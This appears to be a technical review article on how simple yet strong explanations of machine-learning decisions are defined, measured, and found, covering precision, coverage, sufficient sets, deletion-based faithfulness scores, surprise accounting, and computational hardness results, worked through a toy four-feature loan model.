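# Simple and Strong Explanations of Model Decisions: How They Are Found, Measured and Tested

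## What makes an explanation of a decision simple and strong

An explanation of a model's decision is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why it approved a loan application or classed a film review as favourable. Many methods in explainable AI search for explanations that are both simple and strong. An explanation is simple if it contains little, for example two facts about a loan applicant instead of forty. It is strong if a person who knows it can predict the model's decisions well.

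An explanation needs to be both simple and strong, because either quality is easy to get alone. A printout of the whole model predicts every decision, but nobody can read it. One arbitrary fact is easy to read but predicts little. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to a model unless it is a complete description of that model. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies in which people hold about seven separate items in short-term memory and cope with only four or five interacting variables.

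A classifier is a function that takes a record made up of features, such as an income or the words of a text, and returns a label from a fixed list. The decision is the label for one record. Many explanation methods don't need to look inside the model, because they work by submitting chosen inputs and reading the labels it returns. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) separates imitating a classifier everywhere with a readable model from explaining a single outcome. The search for short, strong explanations mostly concerns single outcomes, but it also involves imitation models.

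A small loan model with four yes-or-no features illustrates all the basic ideas. The features are high income (A), low debt (B), a guarantor (C) and long employment (D). The model approves an application if A and B both hold, or if C and D both hold. One applicant has all four features, so the model approves her loan.

### Forms an explanation can take

The simplest explanation is a set of features, such as {A, B}, where A is high income and B is low debt. It can also be written as an if-then rule: if income is high and debt is low, the model approves. The two forms are equivalent for yes-or-no features, but a rule can also contain a range of values, so it applies to people whose numbers differ from the applicant's. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives such a rule for a model of loans on the Lending Club website: if the credit score is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad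 loan.

A short weighted sum attaches a number to each feature it uses. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a model that sets a customer's interest rate at 8 per cent. In their sum, a low debt ratio subtracts 3 points and a short credit history adds 11. A set listing only the two features would not show that they move the rate in opposite directions.

A counterfactual edit is a change to the input made to see whether the decision changes. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a contrastive reason as a set of features that someone could alter to change the prediction. In the loan model, no single change makes the applicant lose her loan, because one of the two pairs always remains intact. She loses it only if a feature in each pair changes, for example if she loses both her high income and her guarantor.

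Finally, an explanation can be a sentence in ordinary language, such as "she earns well and owes little". Such a sentence does not specify exactly which inputs it applies to, so its strength can be judged only when a reader or another model uses it to predict something.

### Precision, coverage and fidelity

Measuring strength requires a rule for drawing random inputs, called the reference distribution. Suppose the 16 combinations of the four features are equally likely. Four of them contain both A and B, four contain both C and D, and the combination with all four features is in both groups, so the model approves 7 of the 16.

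Precision is the probability that the model gives the same decision on a random input that matches the explanation. For a model f, an input x and a set of features S, it is

precision(S) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ),

where z is a random input from the reference distribution. One minus precision is the relevance error. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the explanation applies, here the probability that z agrees with x on S.

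The explanation {A} covers the eight of 16 combinations that include high income, so its coverage is 1/2. The model approves five of those eight, the four with low debt and the one without it that has both a guarantor and long employment, so the precision is 0.625. With {A, C} fixed, only B and D can vary, and the model refuses one of the four combinations, the one missing both, so the precision is 0.75. With {A, B} fixed, the model approves all four combinations, so the precision is 1.

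| Explanation | Number of features | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| {A} | 1 | 1/2 | 0.625 |
| {A, C} | 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| {A, B} | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| {C, D} | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 3 | 1/8 | 1 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 4 | 1/16 | 1 |

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate, a simple stand-in model, agrees with the original model over a whole set of inputs. The surrogate built from {A, B}, "approve exactly if A and B", has a fidelity of 13/16 because it wrongly refuses the three combinations in which C and D hold but A and B do not both hold. The feature set {A, B} had perfect precision because it makes no prediction about applicants who lack A or B, whereas the surrogate has to predict for every applicant.

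All these figures depend on the reference distribution. Suppose we draw only from the applicant and the four people who differ from her in one feature, instead of from all 16 combinations. The model approves all five. {A} and the empty explanation then both have precision 1, while the fidelity of the surrogate "approve exactly if A and B" drops to 3/5 and that of "approve everybody" is 5/5. Koriche and colleagues make the choice of distribution explicit with a parameter that controls how tightly the random inputs cluster around the input being explained. When the parameter is zero, all inputs are equally likely.

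### Sufficient sets

Fixing the values of A and B guarantees approval, whatever values the other features take. A set of features with this property is called a sufficient set, a "sufficient reason" or an "abductive explanation". {A, B, C} is also sufficient, but C is unnecessary. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features.

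Every smallest set is minimal, but some minimal sets are larger than the smallest. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives an admissions example in which a failed essay and a failed interview are together enough for rejection. A failed interview, an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average are also enough together. Both sets are minimal because neither would be enough with an item removed, but the second is not smallest because it has three items and the first has two.

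*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes a hitting-set duality between sufficient sets and counterfactual edits. Every minimal set of changes that can flip the decision shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set, and vice versa. In the loan model, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, so the minimal sets of changes are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The pair {A, C} is a poor guarantee of approval, with a precision of 0.75, but changing both features is one of the smallest edits that would lose the loan.

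When every input has the same fixed list of features, a sufficient set always exists, because one can fix the whole input. For inputs that vary in size, such as texts and molecules, a sufficient set may not exist. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "great", a favourable review that also occurs inside the unfavourable "not great". If an explanation is a stretch of text and applies to every text that contains it, even the complete review does not guarantee its own label. Weinbauer and colleagues found such inputs in nine of the ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text they searched. In the sentiment dataset SST-2, they make up 21 per cent of the entries, partly because many entries are fragments of other entries.

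### Two versions of the search problem

Looking for a simple and strong explanation means optimising one quality while holding the other fixed, and this can go either way.

- **Fixed size.** Choose a limit k, and among all explanations with at most k features find the one with the highest precision.
- **Fixed strength.** Choose a required precision τ, and find the smallest explanation that reaches it.

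In the loan model, if an explanation is limited to one feature, any single feature gives a precision of 0.625. If the limit is two, {A, B} and {C, D} each give a precision of 1. Requiring a precision of 0.95 leads to the same two pairs. Requiring 0.7 also takes two features, but {A, C} then passes as well, although it is weaker than {A, B} and no shorter. The fixed-strength version therefore needs a way to choose among the explanations that pass.

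Published methods use different versions. LIME, the method of *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a weighted sum with at most K features and minimises its disagreement with the model near the input. This is the fixed-size version, with local fidelity as the strength. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) look for the shortest rule whose precision is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error they tolerate. Two years later, in *Anchors*, they kept the precision requirement but preferred the rule with the largest coverage, noting that short rules tend to cover more. Coverage would not decide between {A, C} and {A, B}, because both apply to a quarter of the inputs.

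Solving the fixed-size version for every k gives a curve of best trade-offs. For the loan, the curve starts at 0.4375 with no features, rises to 0.625 with one, reaches 1 with two and stays there. {A, C} lies below the curve because another pair does better at the same size. Fidelity gives a different curve. The best surrogates that consult zero, one, two, three and four features agree with the loan model on 9, 11, 13, 13 and 16 of the 16 combinations. Two features are enough to guarantee this one approval, but matching the model on all 16 combinations takes all four.

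On larger models, the curve shows how much certainty a reader gives up for brevity. Koriche and colleagues imagine an approved loan applicant. Fully guaranteeing the decision might take six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account. Two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30 per cent, might leave a relevance error of only 0.02. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports computed results for a dataset of spam e-mail, where the average explanation shrank from 10 features to 5 while its precision stayed above 0.95. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues varied ε to draw the curve with coverage in place of size.

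The curve never falls as the size limit grows, because a larger limit still allows smaller explanations. But adding a true fact to a particular explanation can weaken it. Suppose a different applicant has high income, a guarantor and long employment but also high debt. The model approves her through C and D. With no features fixed, the chance of approval is 7/16, and fixing only her high debt lowers it to 1/4. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a decision tree with three features in which the complete input has precision 1, the empty set has 5/8, and every set of two features has less than 5/8. A search that drops features one at a time always reaches a minimal sufficient set. If the required precision is only 5/8, however, the same search stops at all three features in this tree, although the empty set is already precise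 enough.

There may also be more than one best explanation. {C, D} matches {A, B} in size, coverage and precision, and the surrogate "approve exactly if C and D" has the same fidelity of 13/16. Neither version of the search problem favours one pair over the other, and a reader who sees only {A, B} may wrongly conclude that the guarantor was irrelevant. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) address this by defining the complete reason for a decision, which joins all its minimal sufficient sets with "or". For the applicant with all four features, it is "(A and B) or (C and D)". They reserve the word "because" for decisions that have only one minimal sufficient set. By that standard, it is wrong to say that the model approved her because of her income and debt, though it would be right for someone with A, B and C but not D. Darwiche and Hirth note that a decision can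 have a very large number of minimal sufficient sets, so the complete reason can be long.

### Predicting a decision and describing a computation

Two programs could implement the loan model. One checks income and debt first and stops if both are in order, so it never reads our applicant's guarantor and employment entries. The other checks guarantor and employment first and never reads her income or debt. Both return the same decision on all 16 combinations, so {A, B} has precision 1 for both, but it describes how only one of them reached its decision.

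This gap between predicting a decision and describing the computation behind it also exists outside toy examples. Darwiche and Hirth study Bayesian network classifiers, which calculate with probabilities, after a compiler has turned them into decision diagrams, which follow a path of yes-or-no tests. The diagram agrees with the network on every input, so a sufficient set found by analysing the diagram is equally valid for the network, even though the network computes its decisions very differently.

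A surrogate can predict well even if it differs even more from the model's computation. "Approve if at least three of the four features hold" agrees with the loan model on 14 of the 16 combinations, one more than "approve exactly if A and B". But neither program counts features, and the model's rule depends on particular pairs of them.

Whether prediction is enough depends on what the explanation is for. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the question of whether people understand a model well enough to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs as central to interpretability. Guidotti and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers have mostly tried to describe how opaque models work, while data-mining researchers have been more interested in explaining decisions, even without knowing how the models work. The loan applicant who wants to know whether she can release her guarantor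 needs only a correct prediction, which {A, B} gives her. An engineer looking for a faulty line of code needs to know which program ran. Precision, coverage and fidelity cannot distinguish the two programs, because all three are calculated from inputs and outputs, which are the same for both. The engineer would have to open the program and see which entries it reads.

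## How complexity and strength are measured

Researchers can measure an explanation's complexity by counting its features and its strength by computing its precision. They also use several other measures, and two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The explanation a search finds therefore depends on the measure it optimises.

### Complexity

The usual measure of complexity is the number of features in a feature set or conditions in a rule. For a surrogate made of several rules, it is the number of rules and their average length. These counts are easy to compute, but they give every item the same weight. The *Anchors* rule for Lending Club loans has a single condition, a credit score of 649 or less, yet a credit score is calculated by a formula from years of borrowing. Someone who doesn't know the formula has only one item to remember but little idea what it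 means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) raise this objection in *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper on how to judge accounts of a neural network's inner workings, and add that it is not always clear what counts as one item.

Counts also suit weighted sums badly, because a sum can contain many features with tiny weights. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy instead. They start from an attribution, which is a list of weights with one weight w for each feature, and turn the weights into shares of the total:

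p_i = |w_i| / (|w_1| + ... + |w_d|)

complexity = −(p_1 ln p_1 + ... + p_d ln p_d)

An attribution with all its weight on one feature has complexity 0. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and three equal shares give about 1.10.

Entropy and the number of features can rank explanations differently. An attribution with a share of 0.9 on one feature and 0.01 on each of ten others has an entropy of 0.56 nats, while two equal shares give 0.69, so by entropy the explanation with eleven features is simpler than the one with two. Entropy also ignores the sign of a weight. In the interest-rate example of Koriche and colleagues, the weights −3 and +11 give 0.52 nats, and so would +3 and +11. Bhatt and colleagues point out that averaging the results of several methods can increase complexity. If one method puts all the weight on one feature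 and another puts it all on a second feature, both attributions have the lowest possible complexity, but their average has the highest possible for two features.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write an explanation in a fixed code. Naming two features out of four means choosing one of 6 pairs, which takes 2.6 bits. Naming two out of a thousand means choosing one of 499,500 pairs, which takes 18.9 bits, although the count is two in both cases. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a learned dictionary, and researchers usually measure simplicity by how many items are active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how using description length instead gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and avoided splitting its items needlessly.

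A short code can still be hard to read. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file into a zip archive does not obviously make its contents easier to understand. None of these measures involves a reader, so experiments are needed to test whether people find low-complexity explanations easier to understand.

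### Keeping features and removing them

For text classifiers, researchers often measure strength by deleting words. DeYoung and colleagues defined two such scores in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the class it chose for the full text, and let R be the words in the explanation. Then

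sufficiency score = p(full text) − p(R alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text without R).

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the chosen words alone preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the prediction weakens without them. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score doesn't guarantee that the words form a sufficient set, because it is based on only one shortened text.

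The loan model, which approves if A and B hold or if C and D hold, shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose that removing a feature means the applicant lacks it, and let p be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For the applicant with all four features, the scores are:

| Explanation | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 |
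| {A, C} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 1 |

{A, B} has the best possible sufficiency score and the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because the model still approves the applicant through C and D without A and B. {A, C} has the opposite scores, because removing A and C breaks both routes to approval and keeping only those two completes neither. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that a second set of features was also enough for the same decision. Requiring good scores on both measures leads to {A, B, C} in this example, which is larger than the smallest sufficient set.

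Milder disagreements occur in real data. For a classifier of film reviews, *ERASER* compares words chosen by gradient (how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word) with words chosen by attention (the weight the network gives a word when combining words). Gradient is better on comprehensiveness, at 0.142 against 0.129, while attention is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, at 0.097 against 0.112. The scores sometimes agree, since LIME beats both methods on comprehensiveness (0.187) and sufficiency (0.093). Another measure is the fraction of words that must be removed to change the decision. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in which the best explanations on this measure could have the worst sufficiency scores.

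In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity, which applies to weighted sums, is the average squared gap between the change in output that the weights predict and the actual change when the input is perturbed. If a sum gives high income a weight of 0.5 but the model still approves the loan when high income is removed, the squared gap for that comparison is 0.25. Shanklin and colleagues argue that every such measure rests on three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They think these choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must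 send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. They find that this setting supports some of the choices implicit in one bank's proposed method and leaves others open.

Deleting words also creates out-of-distribution inputs, such as a review reduced to five scattered words. This may explain some odd values in *ERASER*. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the words LIME chose have a sufficiency score of −0.154, meaning the model was more confident when given only those words than when given the whole passage. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore adds "soft" versions of both scores, which randomly blank out parts of each word's numerical representation instead of deleting the word. Soft sufficiency keeps more of a word the more important it is, while soft comprehensiveness removes more.

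Values from different publications may not be comparable even when the scores have the same name. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses logarithms of probabilities and averages the results over several word counts. With logarithms, a drop in probability from 0.8 to 0.4 is as large as a drop from 0.02 to 0.01, whereas under the original definition it is forty times as large.

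### Simulatability

Deletion scores do not work for an explanation written as a sentence, because the sentence may not single out any input words to delete. An experimenter can instead measure simulatability, which is how accurately a person or another model, given the explanation, predicts the original model's output on new inputs. To find out how much the explanation contributed, the experimenter also needs to know how accurate the predictions are without it.

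In the loan model, someone told that high income and low debt guarantee approval might predict refusal for everyone else. This person is using the surrogate "approve exactly if A and B", which is right on 13 of the 16 combinations, while always guessing "refuse" is right on 9. Another reader might conclude that any two good features are enough, which is right on 12 and wrong on the four combinations with exactly one good feature from each pair. Precision depends only on the explanation, the model and the reference distribution. Simulatability also depends on what the reader infers, so the same explanation can score differently with different readers.

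### Changing the reference distribution

So far, all 16 combinations of the loan features have been equally likely. Suppose instead that guarantors and long employment are common, so that C and D each hold with probability 0.9. A and B still hold with probability 0.5, and all four features are still independent. Once A is fixed, the model refuses only if B is missing and C and D do not both hold. This now has probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.095, so the precision of {A} is 0.905.

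| Explanation | Precision, all features at 0.5 | Precision, C and D at 0.9 | Coverage, C and D at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4375 | 0.8575 | 1 |
| {A} | 0.625 | 0.905 | 0.5 |
| {C} | 0.625 | 0.925 | 0.9 |
| {A, C} | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {C, D} | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Both versions of the search problem now have different answers, even though the model is the same. With a limit of one feature, {C} now beats {A}, where the two used to tie. With a required precision of 0.9, one feature is now enough, where it used to take two. The pairs {A, B} and {C, D} now also differ in coverage, with {A, B} applying to 25 per cent of applicants and {C, D} to 81 per cent.

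We can learn little about high income from the higher precision of {A}, because the model already approves 85.75 per cent of applicants when no features are fixed. Knowing that income is high adds less than five percentage points, compared with almost nineteen under the original distribution. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret without the precision of the empty explanation. Only the sufficient sets keep their precision under both distributions.

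Measures that remove features have a similar problem, because something has to replace the removed features. Bhatt and colleagues score an attribution by the correlation between the weights it gives a group of features and the change in output when those features are set to a baseline value. They list several proposed baselines, including the average of the training data and an input for which the model's output is close to zero. In the loan model, removing a feature meant that the applicant lacked it. If a removed guarantor or employment record is instead set to its most common value, which is now "present", the sufficiency scores of {A} and the empty explanation both improve from 1 to 0.

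### Limits from algorithmic information theory

The curve of best trade-offs between size and strength can be defined for every explanation that a computer could run. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function g that imitates the model f. Its complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. With E(f, g) for the error of the imitation, the explanation error function is

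ε_f(k) = the smallest E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k,

and its dual, the explanation complexity function, is

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k for which some g with K(g) ≤ k has E(f, g) ≤ δ.

These are the fixed-size and fixed-strength versions of the search, applied to surrogates. Rao proves that ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ), so each function determines the other.

If E is the worst error on any input, an explanation with no error needs at least K(f) bits, the length of the shortest program for f, because any program that matches f on every input is itself a program for f. A shorter explanation must be wrong on at least one input. But it could be wrong on only one input in a million, so the theorem does not rule out explanations that are much shorter than the model and almost always right.

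Two of Rao's stronger claims do not follow from the proofs given for them. The first is that, for a random yes-or-no function of n bits, almost any reduction in length forces an error on at least a quarter of the inputs. But with 20 bits there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a program could list the correct output for all but a thousand of them. It would be nearly a thousand bits shorter than the full list and wrong on less than 0.1 per cent of inputs. The second claim is that an explanation valid near one input needs only a logarithmic number of bits. The proof describes a program that returns a separate value for each small region around the input, but does not count the bits needed to store those values. For a given number of bits, though, the lowest achievable worst-case error is no higher near one input than over all inputs.

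No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function, so nobody can draw these curves exactly for models in general. Rao offers substitutes for particular kinds of surrogate, such as on the order of n log n bits for a weighted sum of n features and |T| log |T| bits for a decision tree with |T| nodes. A search among decision trees can show that a certain length is enough, but it cannot rule out a shorter program of another kind.

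Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, include the difficulty of the model's task. They prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation short enough to read, and complete faithfulness. An explanation e is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any accuracy. For an input x and a correct output y, they show that

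−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct output, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits per character, C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant. The idea is that the explanation gives access to the model's probabilities, and specifying y with those probabilities takes about −log Q(y | x) more bits. The explanation and these extra bits together form a program that produces y from x, so their total length cannot be much less than C(y | x).

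Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer has 10,000 bits and the model gives that answer a probability of 2 to the power −1,000. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on this one input needs 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 bits, or nearly 1,300 characters at seven bits each. A person could read that, so the theorem is a practical obstacle only when the gap between the two numbers is much larger. Suzuki and Wang argue that the gap does not vanish in general, but they concede that the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible to compute. They also leave partly faithful explanations, which are most of what search methods return, to future work. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

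### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI research organisation, has proposed expressing complexity and strength in the same unit, bits. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by its total surprise, where lower is better. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains after the explanation is given. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits.

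ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight yes-or-no inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, which a final gate joins. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

One can start with the fact that the final gate is an OR gate, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

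The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. There are 15 pairs of corresponding positions, and in each pair the two halves either always match or always differ, depending on the layer. Stating this pattern takes 15 more bits. It implies that the two signals reaching the final gate tend to be opposite, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125 and lowers the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, to about 91.17. The total therefore falls by only about 0.08 bits.

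Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this for 7 pairs takes 7 bits. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always true, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
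| and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| and the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Measuring complexity and strength in a common unit determines how much strength an extra detail must add, which separate measures of size and precision cannot do. The example also shows that a step-by-step search can stop too early. If the search required a clear improvement at each step, it would stop before the NOT gates, even though they make the large saving at the next step possible.

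Surprise accounting suits regularities over many inputs better than single decisions. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, the decision carries 1 bit of surprise, so an explanation longer than 1 bit can't lower the total surprise for that decision alone. A longer explanation has to hold for many other inputs as well to lower the total.

### Several virtues or one score

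Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for judging explanations by explanatory virtues, a set of qualities they take from the philosophy of science. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that was not available when it was made, which is close to simulatability on new inputs. It is hard to vary if no small edit improves its balance of accuracy and complexity. Their list also includes unification, the ability to connect separate observations.

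Explanations are judged on several virtues partly because accuracy alone may not decide between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but contradictory accounts of the same model's mechanism. A single score can also hide a specific weakness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that explanations by circuits, which identify the parts of a network responsible for a task, do well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because researchers mostly study each circuit separately. Simplicity itself can be measured in different ways, and a count and a description length can rank two explanations differently.

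A search algorithm needs a single score, or a limit on every quality except one, to choose between two explanations when each is better in some respect. ARC wants to minimise total surprise by gradient descent, which improves a score through many small adjustments. Bhatt and colleagues name three criteria for a good attribution, but their procedures lower complexity and sensitivity (how much the explanation changes between similar inputs) separately. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "hard to vary" by a single formula, the logarithm of accuracy minus complexity.

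The two positions are compatible if searching and judging use different measures. A search can optimise precision under a size limit, and its designers can then test the resulting explanation for simulatability or under another reference distribution. Such a test is more informative than the optimised score, which will be high partly because the search selected for it.

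## Mathematical results: how hard the search is

Once researchers have chosen how to measure complexity and strength, finding the best explanation is a computational problem. A program can solve it for the four-feature loan model by trying every set of features. Models with many features have too many sets to try. For many kinds of model, researchers have proved, under assumptions that nearly all computer scientists accept, that no fast method works in every case. These proofs apply to explanations that are sets of features, with strength measured by precision.

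### Choosing a set and counting inputs

Suppose a model has 40 yes-or-no features and we want the most precise set of five. There are 658,008 such sets. Fixing five features leaves 35 free, so about 34 billion inputs match each set. A computer that checked a billion inputs per second would need about 260 days. The search takes this long because there are many sets to compare and many matching inputs to count for each one.

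Finding the smallest explanation can be hard even when checking one requires no counting. For example, a model might approve a project if every task has at least one qualified person on the team. Each feature records whether a particular person is on the team, and in the approved project being explained, everyone is. A set of people guarantees approval if it includes someone qualified for every task, which is easy to check task by task. But finding the smallest such set is the set cover problem, and no known method for solving it is always fast.

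Computing an explanation's precision can be hard even when the explanation has already been chosen. Suppose a model gives each feature some points and approves an applicant whose total reaches a threshold. The precision of the empty explanation depends on how many combinations of features reach the threshold. Counting them is equivalent to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, another problem with no known fast method that gives the exact answer in every case.

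"Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every subset is not fast, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets.

### Guarantees without exceptions

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-or-no features and two possible labels. A decision tree checks one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf with a label. A linear model adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. The third kind is a neural network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

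| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | fast | complete for the second level |
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| How many matching inputs get label 1? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

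NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the decision tree, the proof is the feature set, which the computer checks by following every branch that the fixed values allow and confirming that all the leaves it reaches have the same label. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as everything else in NP, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

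Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for decision trees. The path from the root to a leaf is already a sufficient set, which is why decision trees have a reputation for being easy to explain, but that path can contain unnecessary tests.

For a linear model, a program can find the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision by ranking them. Suppose high income is worth 3 points, low debt 2, a guarantor 2 and long employment 1, and the model approves anyone with at least 5. For an applicant who has all four, fixing only income guarantees 3 points, which is too few, but fixing income and debt guarantees 5. No other pair guarantees more, so the program only has to add features from most points to fewest until the total reaches the threshold.

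Neural networks are harder because even checking whether a single set is sufficient is difficult. One matching input with a different label proves that a set is not sufficient. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs like this form the class coNP. To find the smallest sufficient set, a program must find a set for which no such counterexample exists. Problems of the form "there is a choice such that, for all completions, the label stays the same" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even a computer that could answer any NP question in one step would still have to search among the sets.

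Barceló and colleagues' hardness results hold even for networks with few layers. They also use a finer classification of difficulty to show that, if a standard kind of conjecture about that classification is true, finding the smallest counterfactual edit is harder for a class of 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

Finding a sufficient set that is only close to the smallest is still hard. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) cites a 2001 result by Umans for circuits of logic gates. For a circuit of size m and any ε above zero, finding a sufficient set within a factor of m^(1−ε) of the smallest is as hard as any problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

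A minimal sufficient set, from which no feature can be dropped, is easier to find. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a program can start with the whole input and try dropping each feature once, which takes 40 checks for 40 features. Each check is fast for a decision tree or a linear model. For a neural network, each check is a coNP-complete problem of the kind network verifiers are designed for.

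Models made of many readable parts can lose this advantage. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding even a minimal sufficient set is coNP-hard for a majority vote of decision trees, even when each tree has a fixed small size. It is also coNP-hard for a single collection of if-then rules with a default label, even if every rule is short.

### Guarantees that allow exceptions

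Lowering the required precision below 1 can make explanations shorter, but it usually makes the search harder. A single counterexample no longer rules out a set, so a program has to count the counterexamples.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with all inputs equally likely. Deciding whether some set of at most k features has a precision of at least τ, where τ is at least 1/2 and below 1, is complete for the class NP^PP. PP contains the questions of whether more than half of all random choices lead to a "yes". NP^PP contains the questions that an NP search could settle if it could get the answer to any PP question instantly. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that researchers assume NP^PP is significantly harder than either NP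 or PP. The problem is at least as hard for neural networks, because a neural network can imitate any such circuit without becoming much larger.

Sampling removes most of the difficulty of counting. Wäldchen and colleagues relax the question so that an algorithm only has to tell sets with precision at least τ from sets with precision below τ − γ, where γ is a small gap. Either answer is acceptable for sets in between. About 2 ln(3)/γ² random inputs are then enough to check one set, regardless of the number of features. For a gap of 0.05, that is 879 inputs. The answer is wrong at most a third of the time, and repeating the test makes errors as rare as we like.

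Choosing the features is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above zero. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the factor is about 500. Returning the whole input always comes within a factor of d, so the theorem rules out any guarantee substantially better than this useless one. The theorem holds even with the gap in precision.

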